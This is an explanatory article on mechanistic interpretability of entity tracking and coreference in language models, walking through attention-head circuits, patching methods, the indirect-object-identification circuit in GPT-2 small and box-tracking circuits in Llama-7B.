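# Circuits for entity tracking and coreference in language models, and how training forms them

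## What the model has to do and how researchers look inside it

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Most current ones, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. To continue a story or a conversation, the model has to keep track of the people and things in it, including who did what, who owns what, and whom a word such as "she" refers to. Programmers don't write rules for this. The mechanisms form during training, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of trained networks, try to find out what they are.

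Two unfinished sentences show the task:

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to …
- Paul baked a pie for Ann, and she thanked …

Most readers will fill in "Mary" and "him" at once. Researchers call the test in the store sentence indirect object identification (IOI), because the missing word names the person who receives the drink. Readers can infer that this is Mary because John already appears as the giver.

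Understanding the pie sentence requires tracking coreference, the relation between two expressions that refer to the same person or thing. "She" refers to Ann, and the missing "him" refers to Paul. In the standard coreference task, which *DiscoTrack* (2025) adapts for language models, a system sorts all the expressions in a text into clusters, one for each entity.

If a text states that Ann loves the pie and Paul loves the soup, a model needs some internal link between "Ann" and "the pie" to answer what Ann loves. Researchers call this link binding. It differs from coreference because "Ann" and "the pie" refer to different things.

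Entity tracking, the broadest of these terms, means keeping a record of the people and things in a text and of what is currently true of each. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, tested it by describing an initial state and a series of changes, then asking for the final state. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, give the example of someone taking a key out of a box that held only a key. A reader infers, without being told, that the box is now empty. *DiscoTrack* treats entity tracking as roughly the same as coreference, while Kim and Schuster focus on changes of state.

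Even models small enough for researchers to examine in detail can do some of this. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which objects move between places, and asked where an object ended up. Human readers, under time pressure, got 75 to 79 percent right. In the openly published Pythia family of models, accuracy rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to 89.6 percent at 12 billion, and reached human level at 410 million. Earlier work on a more artificial task with numbered boxes had found no such ability in text-only models of up to 175 billion parameters. Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that the artificial format explains the difference, but the older task also asked what a box contained, not where an object was.

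To get from the text to the right word, a model has to identify the entities, mark their roles, and retrieve the one it needs. We call this sequence a reference chain. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models carry out these steps separately.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

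$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct token is "Mary", the loss is 0.11 when the model gave it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. Gradient descent then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average loss, and moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this very many times.

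The loss has no term for names, pronouns or roles. Saying that structure for tracking them "self-organises" means only that gradient descent on this loss forms the structure without anyone designing it. It does not imply that the model has a plan. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly say of neural networks in general that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

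Researchers usually measure performance on the store sentence by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured it for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model often used in this kind of study. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name still had an average probability of only 49 percent, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference excludes those words and compares only the two names.

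### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts off the residual stream at that token's position: a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, a layer consists of two additions:

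$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. The logits are close to a linear function of that vector, so a researcher can calculate how much one head's output added directly to the logit for "Mary" and to the logit for "John". The calculation is slightly inexact because transformers also rescale the stream at certain points (layer normalisation).

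The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The model learns the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$, while $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, which in the original transformer replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number that $\sigma$ outputs is the activity of one neuron. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This difficulty is one reason much of the early work focused on attention heads.

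An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x$ at each position: a query $q = W_Q x$, a key $k = W_K x$ and a value $v = W_V x$. For a position $t$ and each position $s$ up to and including it, the head compares the query at $t$ with the key at $s$:

$$a_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

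The weight $a_{t,s}$ is the share of position $t$'s attention that goes to position $s$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector, keeps the scores from growing with $d$. Suppose that at the last word of the store sentence the scaled score is 4 for "Mary", 1 for each "John" and very low for everything else. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.91 for "Mary" and 0.045 for each "John". The head's output is then mostly the value vector from "Mary", which the matrix $W_O$ converts into a form the head can add to the residual stream.

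### Where a head reads and what it copies

In this formula, the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head reads, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named these the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit, and showed that researchers can study them separately. Once a head has given a token a certain weight, its effect on the output depends only on the token and that weight.

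This separation has a drawback that shows up in very small models. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its choice of source word and its effect on the output are determined separately.

The same limit applies to the store sentence. If a head's output-value part copies any name it reads, the query-key part has to select Mary. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained a one-layer, single-head model on a stripped-down version of the task. The model gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. Its head copied names from the text but did not favor the correct one.

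Heads in different layers can divide this work, because a later head reads a residual stream to which earlier heads have already added. The earlier output can enter the later head in any of these ways:

- **Through the query (Q-composition).** The earlier head writes something at the position that is doing the reading, and this changes where the later head reads. For example, a signal at the last word that John has occurred twice could turn a later head away from "John".
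- **Through the key (K-composition).** The earlier head writes something at the position that the later head might read, and this changes how well that position matches a query.
- **Through the value (V-composition).** The later head picks up and passes on something that the earlier head had already moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. A head that finds the subject of a clause and a head that finds the previous clause could together find the subject of the previous clause.

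A set of components and connections that is claimed to carry out one task is a circuit.

### The induction head

The simplest well-understood case of two heads working in sequence is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has occurred before. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, where the likely continuation is "Sally".

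A head in an early layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of "Sally" also holds information about "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer, the induction head, forms a query that matches positions holding that information. It attends to "Sally", and its output-value part copies "Sally" into the prediction. The induction head depends on the previous-token head because its keys use that head's output.

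Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers, but not in models with one. To check that the heads were not relying on familiar phrases, they fed the two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Induction heads tend to appear quite suddenly during training, and large models contain many of them.

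The example also shows why a picture of attention weights is weak evidence. The picture for the induction head correctly shows a strong link from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but it doesn't show that the link depends on another head in an earlier layer. Heads also put weight on some tokens by default and copy almost nothing from them. To learn whether the model's answer depends on a head, researchers have to interfere with that head.

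### Switching parts off and swapping them

In an invented example, a model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 12 on the store sentence, a logit difference of 3. A researcher suspects that one head, H, which writes at the last word, matters for this result.

The crudest test is ablation, which removes the head's output by replacing it with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over many sentences (mean ablation). Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may depend on the head's usual output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used averages instead. An average keeps what is constant across sentences, such as the fact that the head outputs a name, and removes what varies, such as which name.

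Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and saves H's output. The researcher then reruns the original sentence with the saved output in place of H's own, while the rest of the model computes as usual. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, two of the three units depended on information about the original names in H's output.

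Path patching narrows the test to one connection. Suppose H affects the logits directly and also affects the query of a later head, M. The researcher can pass the swapped output only to M's query, while everything else receives H's original output. This shows whether a head affects the answer through another head or directly.

| Change to the run on the store sentence (invented numbers) | Logit difference |
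|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Zeros in place of H's output | 0.4 |
| Average in place of H's output | 1.2 |
| H's output from the Alice sentence | 1.0 |
| The same swap, only on the route from H to M's query | 1.5 |
| The same swap, only on H's direct route to the logits | 2.5 |
| Alice-sentence values everywhere outside a proposed circuit | 2.7 |
| Alice-sentence values everywhere | 0.0 |

In this example, most of H's influence goes through M. The drops on the two routes, 1.5 and 0.5, add up to the total drop of 2, but they might not in a real model.

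The choice of the second sentence affects which components researchers find. The Alice sentence changes all the names, so it reveals any component that handles them. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes only who does the giving, so it picks out components that respond to the names' roles. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that this second, counterfactual input largely defines the task.

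Patching can also test a specific hypothesis about what a head carries, for example that H carries the answer's place in the list of names, first or second, rather than the name itself. The researcher takes H's output from "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", where the answer is Bob, the second name. Inserting this output into the store sentence should produce "John", the second name there, if H carries the place, and "Bob" if H carries the name. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such trials in which the model gives the output that the proposed mechanism predicts. If the model outputs "John" in 80 of 100 trials, the IIA of the place hypothesis is 0.8.

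The trials have to be ones where the rival hypotheses predict different answers. If Bob had been the giver in the second sentence, the answer there would have been Alice, the first name. The place hypothesis would then predict "Mary", which the model answers anyway, so the result would not be evidence for that hypothesis.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory behind this measure. Roughly, an algorithm is a faithful account of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. In practice, the match is a matter of degree. Mueller and colleagues used a method that learns which directions in a vector to swap. At the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, it reached an IIA of 99 percent for the answer to easy science questions, but only 65 percent for the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

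Faithfulness applies to a whole circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if one can ablate every connection outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. Mueller and colleagues express this as a number:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. For the circuit in the table, this gives (2.7 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 0.9. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. It then does better on the task than the full model, so it describes the model less accurately. A circuit should also be small, because one that contains the entire model is perfectly faithful but doesn't show which components matter for the task.

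### How much a patching effect proves

The fall from 3 to 1 shows that, on this sentence, H's output depends on the names and the model's preference for "Mary" depends on H's output. A map of attention weights could not establish this.

However, it does not prove that H favours Mary. The difference could have shrunk because "Mary" fell from 15 to 13, because "John" rose from 12 to 14, or because the patched-in output disrupted the model in general. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise checking the separate logits, although they trust the logit difference more than other measures. Probabilities can be more misleading, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found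 that the choice of measure and the method of altering the input could change what an experiment appeared to show.

Patching also reveals only what differs between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping states between these will find components that handle the two politicians, but it will miss components that determine that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both sentences.

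A head can matter even if swapping its output has little effect. If two heads can each supply the answer, swapping the output of one changes little because the other still supplies it. Some models also contain backup heads that become active only when the usual ones fail.

The direction of the swap also matters. Putting a state from an altered sentence into the original run tests whether the original state was necessary, while putting the original state into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. For example, the previous-token head's output is necessary for induction but not sufficient. If "Aunt Sally … Aunt" is changed to "Doctor Sally … Nurse", nothing matches. Restoring the previous-token head's output puts the trace of "Aunt" back at "Sally", but the query now comes from "Nurse", so the match still fails. Restoring the induction head's own output does restore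 the prediction "Sally", even though everything before it remains wrong, because the saved output already contains the result of the earlier steps.

Whichever direction the swap runs, it can combine states that would never occur together, and the model's reaction may then reveal little about how it normally works. Results also hold only for the kind of sentence in the experiment. For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends using several interventions rather than relying on one. For head H, restoring its output should bring back the preference for "Mary" and removing it should weaken that preference, while swapping unrelated states should do neither. The same should happen in sentences with other names and verbs.

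## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used these methods to trace how GPT-2 small completes the store sentence, and found that a circuit of 26 attention heads is mostly responsible. As far as they knew, nobody had traced a behaviour of a real language model from input to output in such detail. Later studies have reused their test sentences, methods and names for types of heads.

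GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has roughly 100 million parameters, orders of magnitude fewer than the leading models of 2022. Findings about it may not apply to current models.

The researchers chose this task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, cross out any name that occurs more than once, and output the remaining name. They wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

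### The test sentences

The sentences came from 15 templates. One is "Then, [B] and [A] had a long argument. Afterwards [B] said to", where the right answer is A. Most of the others have B giving A an object at some place. The researchers filled the gaps at random from 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. They used only single-token words so that positions line up across sentences.

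Each template has two versions. In the ABBA version, the recipient comes first, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to Mary", while in the BABA version the giver comes first. With only the ABBA version, a model could succeed by always choosing the first name.

For comparison, the researchers wrote corrupted versions of the same sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice and no single answer is right. The researchers used states from these sentences for patching and averages over them for ablation. Averages over the ordinary test sentences would have removed too little, because all of those sentences repeat a name and a head's average output would still carry that information.

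The unaltered model's average logit difference of 3.56 is the baseline for everything below.

### From the repeated name to the answer

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works in four steps at three positions.

1. At "went", the token after the first "John", previous-token heads copy in information about "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", because that position now holds information about "John". Both types write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where.
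3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this signal to the end of the sentence. The S stands for the subject, John.
4. Also at the final "to", in later layers, name mover heads look for a name to copy. The signal turns their queries away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

All three kinds of composition occur in this circuit. The previous-token heads act on the keys of the induction heads, the duplicate-token and induction heads act on the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name movers.

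On repeated text, an induction head at the second "John" would help to predict "went", the word that followed the first "John". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads unexpectedly use the same head's output as a pointer to the first "John".

The table lists the 26 heads. The number before the point is the layer and the number after it is the head, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they write | What they do |
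|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Bring the signal to the end and turn name movers away from "John" |
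| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Mostly take over the copying when the name movers are off |

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the circuit includes 18 percent of them. Each head counts only at the position shown, however, and the circuit makes up just 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a position. (The abstract in one listing of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 28 heads instead of 26.)

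Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 spread their attention over several tokens, and the researchers called them "fuzzy" members of the duplicate-token and induction classes.

### Working backwards from the output

The researchers found the circuit in the opposite order, starting from the logits and asking at each stage which earlier heads mattered. They introduced path patching for this purpose. To measure the influence of one head on one receiver, such as the logits or the query of a later head, they proceeded as follows:

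1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name version, and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the head under test its output from the three-name version and holding every other head at its original output. The MLPs compute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original sentence once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond.

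The other heads can't change in step 2, so the altered output reaches the receiver only by the direct route. The researchers then averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 sentence pairs.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect with the logits as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally favour the right name. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the difference.

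Such a result shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers ran other tests on the three helpful heads. On average, these heads gave 59 percent of their attention to the right name. The more attention they gave to either name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The researchers also calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For all three, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names in general, because the calculation doesn't depend on where they attend in the test sentences.

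A head that copies any name still needs something to direct it to "Mary". The researchers looked for this in the name movers' queries, because they reasoned that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information specific to the task. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a strong effect through the queries. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

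These S-inhibition heads gave about half of their attention to the second "John", but their output also carried information about the position of the first "John", which they did not attend to. Earlier heads must have moved that information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads: 0.1 and 3.0, which attend to the first "John", and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, which attend to "went". A final round of path patching, into the induction heads' keys, identified heads 2.2 and 4.11.

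To check whether these early heads behave the same way outside the templates, the researchers fed the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to a token's earlier occurrence, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that occurrence. These heads' role in the store sentence therefore seems to be one use of a general ability to detect repetition. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test. The researchers also skipped some checks of the weights for lack of time, so the evidence for the duplicate-token heads rests mainly on where they attend and what happens when their output changes.

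### The position signal and the name signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on either the name itself (in effect, "avoid John") or its position (in effect, "avoid the second of the two names"). In the store sentence, either signal leads to "Mary".

To separate them, the researchers took the S-inhibition heads' output from other sentences and inserted it into the original run:

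- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" has the repeated name in the same position as the original, but the name is unrelated.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name, but in the other position.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" reverses both the name and the position.

Further combinations gave six conditions in all, with these average logit differences:

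| Name signal | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, and position matters more. With the name intact and the position reversed, the model preferred the wrong answer. A simple sum fits the results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

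Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, while $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name. For the original name and a reversed position, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The average error was 7 percent of the baseline logit difference.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Reversing the position information in their output lowered the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly did. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8 percent of that effect, so these heads supply little of the name signal.

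Wang and colleagues could not determine exactly what the position signal encoded. Adding text at the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference, which ruled out a simple count from the beginning. They guessed that the signal encoded the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name.

That guess was wrong. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into recurring directions called features. In layer 5, which contains three of the induction heads, they found three features that affected the answer. All three responded to a repeated name according to whether it had first appeared before or after the word "and".

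They then tested the idea without the tool. They replaced the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the repeated name with output from another sentence. That sentence had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 percent of the logit difference, on a scale where replacing the output with zeros counts as 0 percent. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 percent. The signal therefore mostly indicates which side of "and" the name was on, although the remaining 43 percent suggests that the model has other cues too.

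The signal is also very simple when it reaches the name movers. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split the weights of the S-inhibition heads into components that each write along a single direction. They replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one such direction, so that the head passed on nothing from the sentence. By choosing a positive or negative multiple, they could make a name mover avoid either the first or the second name, whatever the names were.

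*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports a similar result for the residual stream at the last word, just after the S-inhibition heads. Swapping only the part of this state that lies along one learned direction between ABBA and BABA sentences made the model prefer the wrong name in 74.8 percent of cases. Swapping the whole state did so in only 54.8 percent, so other differences between the two states must partly counteract the change along that direction.

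### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, because evidence for each link doesn't show that the 26 heads together account for the model's behaviour.

To measure **faithfulness**, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87 percent of the model's performance. This score depends on the ablation method. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a faithfulness of 0.96 for the same circuit when the replacements were averages and 0.64 when they were states from individual three-name sentences.

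Faithfulness is also too easy to achieve. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit from 13 of the heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and the fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so by this measure it did no worse than the 26-head circuit.

**Completeness** means that the circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model has two separate mechanisms that can each supply the answer, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. Removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the full model exposes the omission, because the circuit then fails while the model can still answer using the other mechanism.

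The researchers applied this idea to many sets of heads. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $K$ the set they removed, the gap is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

and it should be small for every possible $K$. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so they sampled. When they removed heads at random or one whole class at a time, the gap for the 26-head circuit stayed small. The 13-head circuit did clearly worse, which justified the additional heads.

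The circuit failed when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove. Starting with nothing removed, the search repeatedly drew a few random heads and removed the one that widened the gap most. It found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. One set it found was heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9. Because such sets mix heads from several classes, it is hard to tell from them what the circuit lacks. The 13-head circuit had similarly large gaps under this search, so the extra heads did not solve the problem.

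The **minimality** test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Removing one head may have little effect because others do the same job, so the researchers first removed a set of other heads and then measured the effect of removing the head itself. For example, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24 with all four S-inhibition heads removed, 1.01 with only 8.10 of the four present, and 0.43 with only 7.3 present. Each of the 26 heads changed the result by at least 1 percent of the model's logit difference in at least one such test. This is a low threshold, and two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, barely met it.

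### Sentences that the model gets wrong

If the model finds the answer by selecting the name that occurs only once, repeating that name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives her the drink. A human reader would still answer "Mary". The model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23.

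As a control, the researchers inserted a similar sentence about John. The model preferred the wrong name only 0.4 percent of the time, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the errors. The experiment supports the account of the circuit because the researchers used that account to predict the errors, although they admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

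It also shows that the account is incomplete. A strict version of the procedure would rule out both names, leaving none to output, yet GPT-2 small chose "Mary" more than three times out of four. The S-inhibition heads attended to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", and the researchers did not analyse how the model weights the two.

The model also makes mistakes on ordinary test sentences, and it makes them more often with certain names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a blog post by ronakrm, tested GPT-2 small on all 9 million sentences that the BABA templates and word lists can produce. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.35 percent of them. Many of the failures had Lisa as the giver. When Lisa gave something to Katie, the average logit difference was 0.02, compared with 1.82 when she gave something to anyone else. Crossing out repeated names should work equally well for every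 name, so it can't explain this pattern. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large failed on fewer than 0.1 percent of the same sentences.

The 26-head circuit reproduces few of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small made 884 errors in 100,000 test sentences, and checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the model. It did so for 99.5 percent of the sentences the model got right, but for only 15 percent of those it got wrong. In the other 85 percent, the circuit gave the correct name. Average scores barely reflect this difference because the model's errors are rare.

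Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing parts and added 63 to the circuit, each the output of a particular head at a particular position. On new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75 percent of the model's errors, up from 14 percent, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of a similar structure reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the errors.

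Some of the missing information came from the object that changes hands, which shouldn't affect who receives it. In the 137 sentences where the extended circuit newly reproduced an error, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object word, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 sentences. In 68 of these, the correction disappeared when the researchers kept the S-inhibition heads' output fixed. The object can therefore change how strongly the S-inhibition heads suppress the giver's name, but Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the word is responsible.

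They also found a route through the keys at the recipient's name, which Wang and colleagues had set aside as unlikely to matter. Five heads in the first layer write information at that position that later changes how well the name matches the name movers' queries. Putting the altered keys into the original circuit was enough to reproduce 35 of the 137 errors. The original circuit therefore explains GPT-2 small's usual success reasonably well but accounts poorly for its errors.

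### What the experiment leaves out

All 15 templates introduce two people joined by "and", repeat one of them as the subject, and end where the other's name should come. Part of the circuit depends on the "and", so a sentence that introduced the two people separately might rely on other heads.

The measure compares only two answers, and the three-name sentences also need a name at the end. The experiments therefore can't identify which parts of the model make it predict a person's name rather than another kind of word.

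The circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on these because only heads move information between positions, and they left all the MLPs running. The circuit's 26 heads can't do the task without the MLPs. Ablating the first MLP was enough to reverse the model's preference. Ablating any one of the others made little difference, but ablating all the others together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The researchers did not determine what the MLPs contribute, and they did not fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

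"Interpretability in the Wild" looked only briefly at a larger model, GPT-2 medium. A small number of heads directly affected the logits there too, but some did not attend to either name, so the mechanism is probably more complicated.

The task also requires very little coreference. The two occurrences of "John" are the same token, and a head can match them without any information about people, as the duplicate-token heads do with random tokens. In "When Mary and John went to the store, he gave a drink to", no name occurs twice. To predict "Mary", a model would have to connect "he" with "John", using what it has learned about names and pronouns. Matching tokens would also fail in a story about two different people called John.

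## Attention-head circuits for boxes and pronouns in larger models

A model can complete the store sentence by matching two copies of the same name, and nothing in the story changes after the names appear. Researchers have since traced attention heads on harder texts, mostly in models with about 2 to 13 billion parameters. In some, objects move from box to box, so the first statement about a box may no longer be true. In others, the model has to choose between "her" and "them", and no repeated word shows which is right.

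### The box task

Most work on changing facts uses a task that Kim and Schuster introduced. A short version reads: "Box 1 contains the book. Box 2 contains the apple. Move the book into Box 2. Box 2 contains …" The right answer is the apple and the book. The full task has seven boxes with up to three objects each, and up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. The scenes are arbitrary so that a model can't guess where an object is from where such objects usually are, as it could in a recipe, where eggs are often in a bowl.

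GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated what a box had contained at the start. Only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models did clearly better, and one of them still gave the correct contents for more than a quarter of boxes that had changed seven times. Kim and Schuster suspected that these models benefited from training on large amounts of code, because writing correct code requires keeping track of variables. But OpenAI had disclosed little about the models, so the comparison could not isolate the cause. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) repeated the test on openly available models and found that training on code helped.

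### A circuit for boxes that stay the same

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the circuit for a version of the task without any operations. The text lists seven objects and their boxes, as in "the apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". Because each object comes before its box in the list but after it in the final phrase, the model can't answer by continuing a phrase it has already seen. Llama-7B gave the right object 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing.

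The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues had done for GPT-2 small. They found 90 heads, then dropped those that contributed less than 1 percent to the circuit's accuracy. The remaining 72 fall into four groups.

| Group | Where it writes | Proposed role | What the label rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, structure reader | "F" in the list | Collects information about its own statement | Attention patterns |
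| C, position detector | "F" in the question | Picks up where the right object is | Interventions |
| B, position transmitter | Final "the" | Passes this position on | Interventions |
| A, value fetcher | Final "the" | Attends to "apple" and copies it | Both |

Path patching showed that all four groups of heads affect the answer, but it did not show what information they carry. To find out, the researchers inserted head outputs from one text into another. Suppose the first text has a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z, and the question is about Box X. The second has a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and the question is about Box C. If a head carries the object itself, inserting its output from the second text into the first should produce "computer". If it carries the object's position, the answer should be "cross", the third object in the first text.

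About 70 percent of the heads in groups B and C carried position, and all the heads in group A carried the object. Group D responded to none of these tests, so the researchers named it after what its heads mainly attend to, the words of their own statement.

The circuit resembles the one in GPT-2 small, except that the position signal directs the copying heads to the right object rather than away from a wrong one.

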